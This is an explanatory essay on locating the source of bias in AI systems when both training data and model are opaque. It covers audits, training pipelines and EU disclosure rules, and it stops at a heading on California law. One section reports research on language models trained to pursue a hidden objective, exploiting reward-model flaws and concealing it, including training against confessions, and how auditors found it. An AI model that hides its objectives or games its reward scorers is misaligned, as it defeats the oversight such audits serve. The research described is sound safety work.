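# The double black box problem: finding the source of AI bias when both training data and model are opaque

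## What is the double black box problem?

The double black box problem is the difficulty of explaining an AI system's outputs when the people who need an explanation can't follow the system's reasoning or examine its training data. It matters most when a system treats groups of people differently. The cause may be the data, the way developers trained the system, or both, and nobody can choose a fix with much confidence without knowing which.

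Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, documented a case of this kind in OpenAI's ChatGPT. They had one of its models, GPT-4o mini, write resumes for applicants in 54 occupations, using sixteen female and sixteen male names matched for popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The model wrote twenty resumes for each pairing of name and occupation, 34,560 in total. On average, the fictional women were 1.6 years younger than the fictional men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. The US Census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, so the model was not reproducing a real age gap.

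Internet text is the obvious possible source of the gap in GPT-4o mini. Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pairing of women with youth in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, and in nine language models trained on billions of words of web text. In one of the nine, GPT-2 Large, the more closely a category of person was linked with men, the more closely it tended to be linked with older age (a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories). But GPT-4o mini was not one of the nine, and these findings don't identify which documents or stage of training produced its gap. According to Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* (2025), companies' secrecy about training makes it nearly impossible to know exactly how such models pick up their biases, and Guilbeault expects the causal explanation to be complex in any case.

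### Origin of the term

The term "double black box problem" comes from medical ethics. In *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) define it by two conditions that both apply: stakeholders cannot understand the reasoning behind a model's outputs, and they cannot access, analyse or curate its training data. They illustrate the first condition with a doctor whose software gives a patient a 73 percent chance of developing breast cancer within five years. When the patient asks how the software arrived at that figure, the doctor cannot say for sure. If the patient had also asked whether the software had learned from many women like her, neither the doctor nor the company that built it could have answered.

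Hatherley and colleagues were writing about federated learning, in which hospitals train one shared model without showing their records to one another or to the developer. They call the result "federation opacity" and contrast it with ordinary deep learning, where developers curate the data themselves. In the journal version, *Federation Opacity and the Promise of Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the same four researchers kept "federation opacity" in the title and abstract but left the double black box out of both.

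ChatGPT falls outside the original definition because OpenAI assembled its own training data. But to almost everyone outside OpenAI, both the training data and the model are opaque. A job applicant, a regulator or an academic cannot see what GPT-4o mini learned from, and it makes no difference to them whether data is withheld for patient privacy or commercial interest.

Extending the definition this far assumes that opacity is relative to a person, so the same corpus can be opaque to an auditor but not to an engineer. It also assumes that data can be opaque to someone who has them. Developers now train models on more than a trillion words, and reading one trillion at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take about 7,600 years. Developers can still search such a corpus and count things in it, so the data are only partly opaque to them.

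The remedies differ too. A company with a secret corpus could open it tomorrow. Hospitals in a federation could not do so without giving up the privacy that led them to federate, although each can still check its own share of the data, as Bak, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Swarm Learning Solve Federation Opacity?*

The wider problem is easier to describe with terms that do not assume a federation. Data opacity means that people who need to examine the training data cannot see them, or cannot make sense of so much data. Model opacity means that people cannot tell why a model gives the outputs it gives, because the developer withholds its internals or because nobody understands them. Even if both were removed, the link between the data and the model would still need explaining. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) uses Anders Søgaard's term "training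 opacity" for the case where experts cannot say how the data gave rise to the model's parameters. Learning algorithms are sensitive to tiny changes in the data, including the order of the examples.

The law professor Ashley Deeks uses "double black box" in a different sense, to describe AI in national security, where state secrecy is the outer box and the inscrutable system is the inner one (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025, *The Double Black Box*).

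### Secrecy, expertise and scale

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why a machine learning classifier may be opaque: its owner keeps it secret, the people looking at it lack the training to read it, or it is too large and complex for even experts to understand. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone made much the same distinctions in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* in June 2026 and matched each reason to a response. If the owner keeps the algorithm secret, someone should test whether the justification for secrecy holds up. If people lack the training to read it, an expert can interpret it. If it is too complex, partial disclosure is still possible, because engineers who cannot explain an individual output can describe what data went in, how they tested the system and how often it errs.

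All three reasons apply to both the training data and the model. OpenAI can withhold a corpus as easily as it withholds a model's internals. A corpus that anyone can download is still useless to a rejected applicant's lawyer who cannot program. Even someone with access and technical skill still faces the complexity of the data and the model.

Cofone regards deliberate secrecy as the most consequential of the three. His view is persuasive when the question is whether a system treats people fairly, since companies often already hold the relevant figures. Finding where a bias came from is harder, because the company may not have any file that contains the answer.

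### How a model learns

A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Software sets these numbers automatically during training. It shows the model examples, measures the error in its output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The training corpus is the full collection of text, images or records that supplies the examples.

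For a language model the basic exercise is to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a fragment of a word). The usual measure of error, or loss, for one prediction is

−log p(next word | preceding words)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that in fact came next. Training lowers the average of this quantity over the corpus. Suppose that in 90 of every 100 sentences where a pronoun follows "the nurse said that", the pronoun is "she", and that nothing earlier in the text helps to predict it. The average loss is then lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 90 percent and the alternatives the remaining 10. A model that has learned its task perfectly has also learned the skew. If the software that produces the text then always picks the likeliest word, "she" appears every time, and the output is more lopsided than the corpus. This is bias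 amplification.

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns to predict a huge corpus. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers typically fine-tune the model on sample conversations, then reward it for answers that human raters or other models prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training techniques, so a modern chatbot reflects more than the statistics of web text. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A series of checkpoints records what the model could do, and which associations it had learned, at different points.

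### What counts as bias

Bias means a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats groups of people, measured against a stated reference. The resume study has an example of each. The model wrote resumes that portrayed women as younger and less experienced, which is stereotyped description. Guilbeault and colleagues then had the model score the resumes from 1 to 100, where unequal treatment could appear. Scores rose with the applicant's age, and each additional year raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's. Over thirty years, that difference adds up to little more than one point, so the effect is statistically clear but small. Young women, however, scored higher than young men.

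The scoring result is also harder to interpret because the model was scoring resumes it had written itself, which differed in content as well as in name. A cleaner test of unequal treatment would use the same resume and change only the name.

The choice of reference can reverse a finding. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compares pictures of American hospital executives from three image generators with the people who actually hold the jobs. Men made up 50.3 percent of the leaders in images from Google's Imagen, which is close to equal representation but below the 60.1 percent in the real workforce. OpenAI's DALL-E showed too many men by either standard, at 86.5 percent. Every chief executive it drew was a man. It also overrepresented men relative to the workforce in a job stereotypically associated with women, since 46 percent of the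 chief nursing officers it drew were men, compared with 9.4 percent in reality.

The right reference depends on its purpose, so calculation alone can't settle the choice. A hospital forecasting its staffing needs might want accuracy, while a publisher illustrating a careers brochure might prefer parity. Guilbeault and colleagues chose age partly because it avoids some of this difficulty, since it is an objective quantity that the census records.

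### Where bias can enter

*Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, a 2025 paper on how language models divide parental duties, traces bias in such models to training data, model specifications, algorithmic constraints, product design and policy decisions. Arranged in the order in which a developer would meet them, the main points of entry are these:

- At collection, some people leave fewer records than others, and some records describe unfair treatment accurately. Hatherley and colleagues mention patients with low health literacy, who are less likely to use online portals and so go missing from the data, and Black patients, who tend to receive weaker pain relief than white patients reporting similar pain. Adding more hospitals would not correct either problem.
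- In filtering, developers discard material they judge to be low in quality, duplicated or offensive. A rule that looks neutral can remove more of one group's writing than another's.
- In labelling, people attach the answers that a model is to learn. At one hospital a first-year resident may label the scans, Hatherley and colleagues observe, while at another several experienced staff do it by consensus. If the two hospitals serve different populations, so does the quality of the labels.
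- The training objective may stand in for something else. Cofone's example is a system that predicts what a patient's care will cost when the institution wants to know what care the patient needs. Where one group has received less care for the same illness, a perfectly accurate forecast of cost will understate that group's need.
- During post-training, raters bring their own ideas of a good answer, and developers decide which kinds of bias to train against. A model can become careful about gender and about age separately and still mishandle older women.
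- In deployment, hidden instructions, output filters and the rule for picking words all shape what a user sees. So does the use to which people put the output. An employer who interviews only the highest scorers can turn a gap of one point into a rejection.

Several of these sources may contribute to a single output, and a later stage can hide bias introduced by an earlier one. Any source on the list could explain the resume gap, except perhaps labelling in the medical sense.

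### What an examiner can see

How well anyone can separate these causes depends on their access to the system. That access ranges roughly from being able to ask it questions, as any customer can, to having everything that went into making it.

| Access | What an examiner can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send inputs and compare the answers across groups (an output audit) | Everything that produced the answers |
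| Queries and company records | Also study error rates, test results and descriptions of the data | Whatever the company did not record or does not hand over |
| Weights (an open-weight model) | Also read and alter the model's internal states | The training data and the course of training |
| Weights and training data | Also search, count and sample the corpus (a corpus audit) | When in training a bias appeared |
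| Weights, data, code and checkpoints (a fully open model) | Also compare stages and, given enough computing power, retrain on altered data | What size and complexity still conceal |

Guilbeault and colleagues could only query GPT-4o mini, but they could measure associations inside GPT-2 Large because OpenAI has published its weights. Real arrangements do not always fit the table's rows. For example, a hospital in a federation has the shared model's weights and its own patients' records, but none of the other members' data.

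Access can also depend on who is asking. Cofone proposes giving the public aggregated performance figures, regulators detailed validation studies, and independent auditors the code under confidentiality agreements. He draws on litigation over nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to the lawsuit, patients who appealed against a denial of coverage won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in five hundred appealed. In March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents, including those on its policies, staff training, performance evaluations and AI review board, but did not require it to publish source code. Broken down by group, records like these could expose a bias that no outsider had suspected, but an examiner would need more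 to determine whether it came from the patient histories used to train the tool or from the target its designers had set.

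## Why is bias harder to locate when both the data and the model are hidden?

Flawed patient histories and a badly chosen target could lead naviHealth's tool to exactly the same estimates. When the data and the model are both hidden, each makes the other a greater obstacle to telling these causes apart, because what an examiner can conclude from either one depends on what they know about the other.

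### One output, several possible causes

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, describe a trained model as the result of an operation:

f = A(S, φ)

Here f is the trained model, S is the training dataset and A is the training algorithm. The configuration, φ, covers the type of network and settings such as its number of layers. A chatbot is trained this way at least twice, in pre-training and in post-training.

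Someone who has the training data S, the algorithm A and the configuration φ can run the training again and get a similar model, but nobody can work backward from a model's answers to identify all three, because many combinations of them lead to much the same answers. A badly skewed corpus and a training method that softens the skew can have the same result as a mildly skewed corpus and a method that exaggerates it. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. Asking the model more questions measures its answers more precisely, but even a perfect measurement would fit more than one cause.

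Suppose a company's chatbot writes short texts about engineers, and 20 percent of the texts feature women. Three different pipelines could have led to that figure.

| Pipeline | Women in the corpus's texts about engineers | Women in the pre-trained checkpoint's texts | Women in the finished model's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 20% |

In pipeline A, the model copies its corpus. In B, pre-training lowers the share by ten points, perhaps because the model learns the commonest pattern too well. In C, pre-training preserves the share and post-training lowers it. In each case the percentages satisfy the same equation:

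finished model = corpus + change in pre-training + change in post-training

An auditor who can only query the finished model knows the left side, 20, but none of the three terms on the right. The auditor therefore can't use output tests to distinguish the pipelines, no matter how many texts they collect.

If the auditor also has the corpus, and women feature in 20 percent of its texts about engineers, the pipeline is A. If they feature in 30 percent, training lowered the figure by ten points, but the auditor can't tell whether this happened in pre-training (B) or post-training (C). If the auditor has the pre-trained checkpoint but not the corpus, and the checkpoint gives 30 percent, the pipeline is C. If it gives 20 percent, post-training didn't change the figure, but the figure could have come from the corpus (A) or fallen during pre-training (B).

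So an auditor with only the corpus or only the checkpoint can identify one pipeline out of three, while an auditor with both can identify all three. Hiding either one makes the other much less useful, which is why the two kinds of opacity are worse together than their separate effects suggest.

The answer matters to the company because the right fix depends on the pipeline. In pipeline A, adding texts about women engineers would probably help. In pipeline C, women already make up a higher share of engineers in the corpus than in the finished model's output, so the company would do better to examine its sample conversations and the instructions it gave its raters.

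Effects that cancel out are even harder to locate. In another pipeline, D, women make up 20 percent of the engineers in the corpus, pre-training lowers the share to 10 percent, and post-training raises it back to 20. An auditor who has only the corpus and the finished model sees 20 percent in both and wrongly concludes that the model copies its data. If women also hold 20 percent of the country's engineering jobs, the model appears unbiased to an auditor who uses the workforce as the reference. But post-training may have corrected only the kinds of request it covered. When a user asks for a short story instead of a profile, or writes in another language, the share could drop back towards 10 percent.

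The pre-trained checkpoint would expose pipeline D. To detect two effects that cancelled within pre-training, the auditor would need earlier checkpoints or a second training run with one setting changed.

### When data and training interact

The equation also assumes that each stage adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the data. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, studied a case where that is not true. They trained image classifiers to decide whether the celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. All the classifiers learned from the same dataset, but the researchers pruned some of them, deleting a share of the weights during training. Developers prune models to fit them on phones and other small devices. The researchers trained 30 models at each level of pruning so that chance differences between training runs would not mislead them.

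Deleting 95 percent of a blond-hair classifier's weights barely changed its overall accuracy, which fell from 94.73 to 93.39 percent. But the rate at which it mislabeled people as blond rose by 49.54 percent for men and 6.32 percent for everyone else. For older men, it roughly doubled. Blond men made up 0.85 percent of the training images, compared with 14 percent for other blond people, and Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning sacrifices performance on rare cases to preserve the average.

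Those percentages are relative to low starting rates. Men's false positive rate rose from 0.93 percent to about 1.4 percent, and everyone else's rose from 4.12 percent to about 4.4 percent, so men still had the lower rate after pruning. The experiment is stronger evidence that pruning moves errors between groups than that pruning made this classifier much less fair.

Comparing the pruned and unpruned models gives very good evidence about causes. Both had the same training data, so the data alone can't explain the difference between them. Pruning alone probably can't explain it either, because the extra errors occurred where examples were scarce. Leaving the weights in place would have prevented those errors, and more photographs of blond men might have too. When two causes combine like this, no single percentage of the bias can be correctly assigned to the data, because the figure depends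 on which change the examiner imagines.

A year later, Sara Hooker, who led that study, made the general case in *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (2021) against the common belief among researchers that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. If that were so, developers could concentrate on cleaning up the data. But the usual fixes, such as showing the model some examples more often or giving them more weight, require developers to know in advance which sensitive features cause the problem. Developers also need complete labels for those features and any proxies for them, such as postcode for race. *Bias in the Machine?* restates both requirements, notes that developers rarely meet them, and warns that a system may pick up on proxies even when they do.

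Developers can also intervene through design choices. Hooker points to the length of training and to differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no individual's record leaves a recognisable trace. Both can change a model's accuracy for groups with few examples. *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (2021) adds the developer's later choice of which of several trained candidates to deploy. Outsiders never see the rejected candidates, so they can't know whether an equally accurate one treated groups more evenly.

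The data can still be a source of bias. Hooker starts from the premise that models can amplify biases already in their training data, and researchers have since measured this effect in several kinds of model. Her argument is a reason to be wary of claims that the corpus caused a bias when only the corpus has been examined.

### Looking for a planted behaviour

Testing whether auditors can find the source of a natural bias is difficult because nobody knows the true source. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* by planting a behaviour themselves. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models (the automatic scorers that stand in for human raters during post-training) and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know about the planted objective then investigated the model.

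The flaws were "biases" in a broader sense than group differences. They were the scorer's odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes, film recommendations, and numbers with needless decimal places. The model first learned of 52 of these preferences from synthetic documents. Later training rewarded it for acting on most of them, but Marks and colleagues left a few out to see whether the model would act on those too.

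Three of the four teams found the objective, using searches of the training data, unusual prompts and sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that break a model's internal states into simpler features. The team that failed was the only one without the model's weights and training data, and could only query the model. This result fits the identification argument, but one failed team is weak evidence. We can't tell whether the missing weights or the missing data mattered more, or whether the other teams were better auditors.

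A later experiment used AI agents, which researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like, whereas people can't replay the game once they know the answer. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the puzzle in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Tools that read the model's internals were key to solving the puzzle, as was semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning. The researchers had used the same puzzle while developing the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

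Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model with the planted objective on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. They repeated two tests that Marks and colleagues had run on the original model. Having the original write the user's next message had revealed information about the planted objective in 1.2 percent of samples, and having it complete a passage about an assistant behaving strangely had done so in 11.4 percent. Both tests revealed almost nothing in the replication after it was trained against confessions.

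One sparse-autoencoder feature in the rebuilt model looked more promising. It became active when the model added a film recommendation or a needless decimal place, and when it read the synthetic documents that had introduced these habits. But Sheshadri and colleagues found the feature by running prompts from the model's own training data, and could connect it to the documents only because they had them. The feature also responded to unrelated chemistry terms, and an outsider with only the weights would have found it much harder to interpret. Since the researchers did not run an auditing game on the new model, they don't know whether the feature would have led a team to the answer.

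The replication also includes a small example of training stages combining to produce a behavior. The earlier documents described the flaws, and the researchers removed every example involving five of them from the post-training data. Post-training still made the model exploit those five more often. An auditor who searched the post-training data for them would have found nothing and might have cleared that stage, even though it had strengthened the behavior.

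Abhay Sheshadri also led a larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and had an AI agent investigate each one, with ten guesses at the end of every attempt. The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 percent with the best tool, which used a second model to produce many varied openings for the target to complete. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse than the best output tools, so the test seems at first to favour outputs over internals. None of the tools searched the training data.

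In one of the 14 behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to users who were researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this by chatting with the model, and tools that examined the model's internals didn't help. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model then produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training conversations had included such users. With that clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

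The versions differed in how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models learned it from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it, so the same behaviour had different sources, much as in pipelines A, B and C. The training also affected how hard the behaviour was to find. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents, and 22.2 percent on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had been trained more effectively not to confess. The agent had to name the behaviour but did not have to identify which kind of training had produced it, so the benchmark measures detection and does not show how well anyone can locate a source.

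Natural bias is often easier to detect than a planted behaviour, but it should be harder to trace. Nobody trained GPT-4o mini to hide the age gap in its resumes, and Guilbeault and colleagues could find it by comparing dates. A planted behaviour comes from a limited set of documents or conversations written for the purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal states, while natural behaviours may be more diffuse. A stereotype absorbed from millions of web pages may also have no comparable set of documents to find. Success in these games is therefore weak evidence that auditors could trace a bias like the one in the resumes.

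### Does anyone need to know the source?

A regulator might not need to find the source of a bias to correct it. It could compare outcomes across groups, order the company to close any unjustified gap, and measure again. Similarly, under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a group even if nobody intended to discriminate. In the invented example, the company could instruct its chatbot to feature women in 30 percent of texts about engineers, which might work equally well whether it used pipeline A, B or C.

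Medicine provides the best support for this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades with only a partial understanding of its action. Evidence that these treatments helped patients justified their use. Confident explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer spreads, until clinical trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. A plausible story about where a model's bias came from could mislead developers in the same way, and the three pipelines show how easy it is to construct one.

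The objection is right about detection and urgent action. A hospital that finds its software sending too few Black patients for treatment should stop relying on it that day, whatever the cause. But measuring outcomes also requires access. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditors only had to estimate differences between groups, one of the simplest tasks in the field, but common privacy measures, such as cutting down or anonymising individual records, could still make their estimates unreliable. Even good estimates can be falsely reassuring. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and that a developer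 who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers only for the cases they cover.

Not knowing the source of a bias does the most harm when someone tries to fix it. An auditor who has only a model's outputs can recommend little beyond training on the examples that went wrong, and Casper and colleagues argue that such corrections are fragile when they leave the root of the problem in place. Their evidence is that other researchers have almost entirely undone models' safety training by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. Corrections for group bias may not be equally fragile, but the invented example illustrates one way they could fail. Suppose the company running pipeline C adds a correction of ten points and reaches 30 percent. In the next version, it changes its post-training for an unrelated reason, which removes the original loss of ten points. If the correction is still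 in place, the figure rises to 40 percent, and the company cannot explain the increase.

Fixing a bias does not usually require a complete explanation of it. To choose a sensible fix for pipeline C, the company needs to know that the share fell in post-training, but not which rater or sample conversation caused the drop. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) uses roughly this level of detail, separating harms that arise in data collection, model development and deployment so that developers can target their remedies better.

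Hiding both the data and the model also makes it harder to assign responsibility for bias. A rejected applicant may not care which stage of training produced the rejection, and the employer may be liable in any case. Even so, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, normally requires someone claiming disparate impact to identify the particular practice that caused it. If the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception can save a claim against an employer with an opaque system, but it doesn't help the employer, the model's developer and the data supplier work out which of them should have acted differently. Casper and colleagues argue that training data and records of design decisions help auditors trace a problem to deliberate choices, and that the prospect of such scrutiny can discourage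 developers from taking risks.

The medical comparison is weakest when a system moves to a new setting. Aspirin keeps the same active ingredient and is tested for a stated use, whereas developers revise chatbots every few months and people use them for tasks that nobody has tested. A new use can cause harm even when the model stays the same. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The prediction matched the records because hospitals had been sending people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the scores to decide who could safely go home, it would have withheld the care that made the scores accurate. Knowing where the pattern came from was enough to foresee this. A trial of the new use might also have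 revealed it, but only after some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care.

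## How much do AI developers disclose about data and models?

Doctors could explain the asthma pattern because they knew how hospitals treated those patients. People outside an AI company have to rely on what the company publishes about how it made a model, which is usually not much. New laws in the European Union and California have pushed companies to publish more since the start of 2026, but very little of the added information would help anyone find the source of a bias.

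### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest survey of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford, MIT and Princeton started in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies use to build chatbots and other products. The researchers check each developer's disclosures against 100 indicators and give one point for each indicator met.

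In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies. The mean was 40.69 points, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The group does not appear to have published a 2026 edition yet.

Companies probably did become less open in 2025, but by less than the 17-point fall in the average score suggests. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to meet. They also added four companies, xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose scores average 21.5. Without those four, the 2025 mean would be about 49. Some of the remaining drop comes from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, had disclosed the computing power and energy it used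 for training in 2024 but did not do so in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to file their own reports, down from 74 percent a year earlier. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from those reports, which companies used to release information for the first time.

Twenty of the 100 indicators concern training data. Twelve cover acquisition, including a company's five largest sources of each kind of data, the instructions it gave people who wrote examples, and why it generated synthetic data. Three cover processing. The other five cover the properties of the data: their size, languages and subject matter, whether any third party has direct access to them, and whether the company describes them well enough for an outsider to reproduce them. Companies tended to score poorly on acquisition and properties,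 as they had on data in the two earlier editions.

Even a full score on these indicators would not establish where a bias came from. A company could report how much of its corpus is news, fiction and computer code without revealing how often the engineers in it are women. Giving a third party direct access to the corpus would be far more useful, because the third party could count them. Disclosing the instructions given to data workers would also be far more useful, because they might explain why a bias shifted during post-training.

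Several companies disclose just as little about the models themselves. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI met none of the four indicators on model information, one of which covers basics such as size and architecture.

Developers can release a model's weights without releasing its training data. The five developers with open-weight models outscored the other eight on average, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although anyone can download their models and study the internals. An auditor who had the pre-trained checkpoint but not the corpus still could not tell pipeline A from pipeline B.

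### The EU's public summaries

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), released nine days before the rule took effect. The Commission described the template as a "common minimal baseline". Its AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the rule took effect. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, the model that wrote the resumes, in 2024, so it does not yet have to publish a summary for that model.

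The template runs to six pages and has three sections, which Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, set out in order to grade the first summaries. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.)

| Part of the template | What a developer states | Possible use in tracing a bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | The developer, the model, the kinds of data (such as text or images) and their approximate size | Little, although an optional comments field has room for details such as region and language |
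| 2.1 Public datasets | Which publicly available datasets it used | An outsider could download and search them |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether it licensed data or obtained them privately from others | Little, because outsiders can't see these data |
| 2.3 Crawled data | Which crawlers it ran and which websites they collected from | An outsider could sample those sites |
| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on data from its own users | A hint about whose conversations shaped the model |
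| 2.5 and 2.6 Synthetic and other data | Which other models generated training data | A bias might come from those models |
| 3. Data processing | How it respected limits on data mining and removed illegal content | Little, because this section does not extend to filters for quality |

Most answers in the summaries are coarse. Kieran Maynard, who has compiled completed summaries into a dataset, says they give a size band and a cut-off date for each kind of data, and a yes or no for each category of source. The law firm Slaughter and May (2025) noted that developers can say less about licensed data than about other kinds. The crawling section requires more detail, since developers must list the top 10 percent of the web domains they collected from. However, MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of that requirement.

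For tracing bias, the larger problem is that the template sorts data by origin rather than by training stage. A developer could complete every field without revealing whether a dataset was used in pre-training or post-training. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) points out that the Commission's notice includes anti-discrimination among the interests the summaries should serve, but that the template accepts very broad ranges for the size of the data.

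Blankvoort and colleagues split the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer had given its name and, separately, its contact details. They scored each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and gave more weight to the important ones. They then averaged the results into a grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and a grade for usefulness (whether people can find the document and understand it). One researcher scored the checks and another verified the scores.

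By 12 January 2026 the researchers had found only five documents to grade. Four were labelled as summaries and covered Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, the Polish model Bielik and Bria AI's image generator Bria 3.2. The fifth was a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that did not mention the AI Act. The researchers found no such document from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

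Apertus did best, with 92.90 percent for transparency and 97.14 percent for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 received 33.30 and 24.54 percent. Microsoft should have said whether it had trained on public data, but instead wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

A developer can earn a high grade by filling in the form well without revealing much about its data. Bria AI got 86.97 and 94.74 percent partly because it trained only on licensed images, about which the template requires little detail. The graders also could not compare any summary with the corpus it described. Bielik's developers came closer to what a bias auditor would want by using the optional comments field to describe the regional and linguistic make-up of their data, which included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. But the graders took points off their summary because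 the list of public datasets referred readers to other papers.

### What the large developers have published since August 2026

The large developers began to publish summaries around the time enforcement started. On 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit developed their grading system at this lab, which is at Trinity College Dublin. By the start of December, the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the lab could not find one.

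| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
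| Midjourney's image and video models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

The tracker and the Transparency Index sometimes rate the same company differently. IBM came first in the 2025 index, but the lab could not find summaries for four of its Granite models. xAI tied for last place in the index, but on the tracker it now gets slightly better marks for Grok 4.5 than Anthropic does for its best models. The two projects measure different things, and a company can do well on one by working hard on a single document.

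The summaries are weakest on the details an outsider would need to investigate. As of August, no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Some wording left it unclear whether the developer had done anything. Microsoft, for example, stated that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. Google used one document to cover whole families of models, even when the models differed significantly. According to Kieran Maynard, Google also answered only three of the six questions about categories of source, while Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered yes to all six, so an auditor cannot use their answers to rule out any category as the cause of a bias.

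Most developers report using Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages released in dated versions, but don't say which version they used. This omission would be easy to correct. An auditor who knew the version could download the same pages and measure how they describe women and men of different ages. The results would only approximate the real corpus, because the developer would have filtered the pages before training, but they would give the auditor a starting point.

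Better summaries may follow. The lab reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance, and Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

### California's AB 2013

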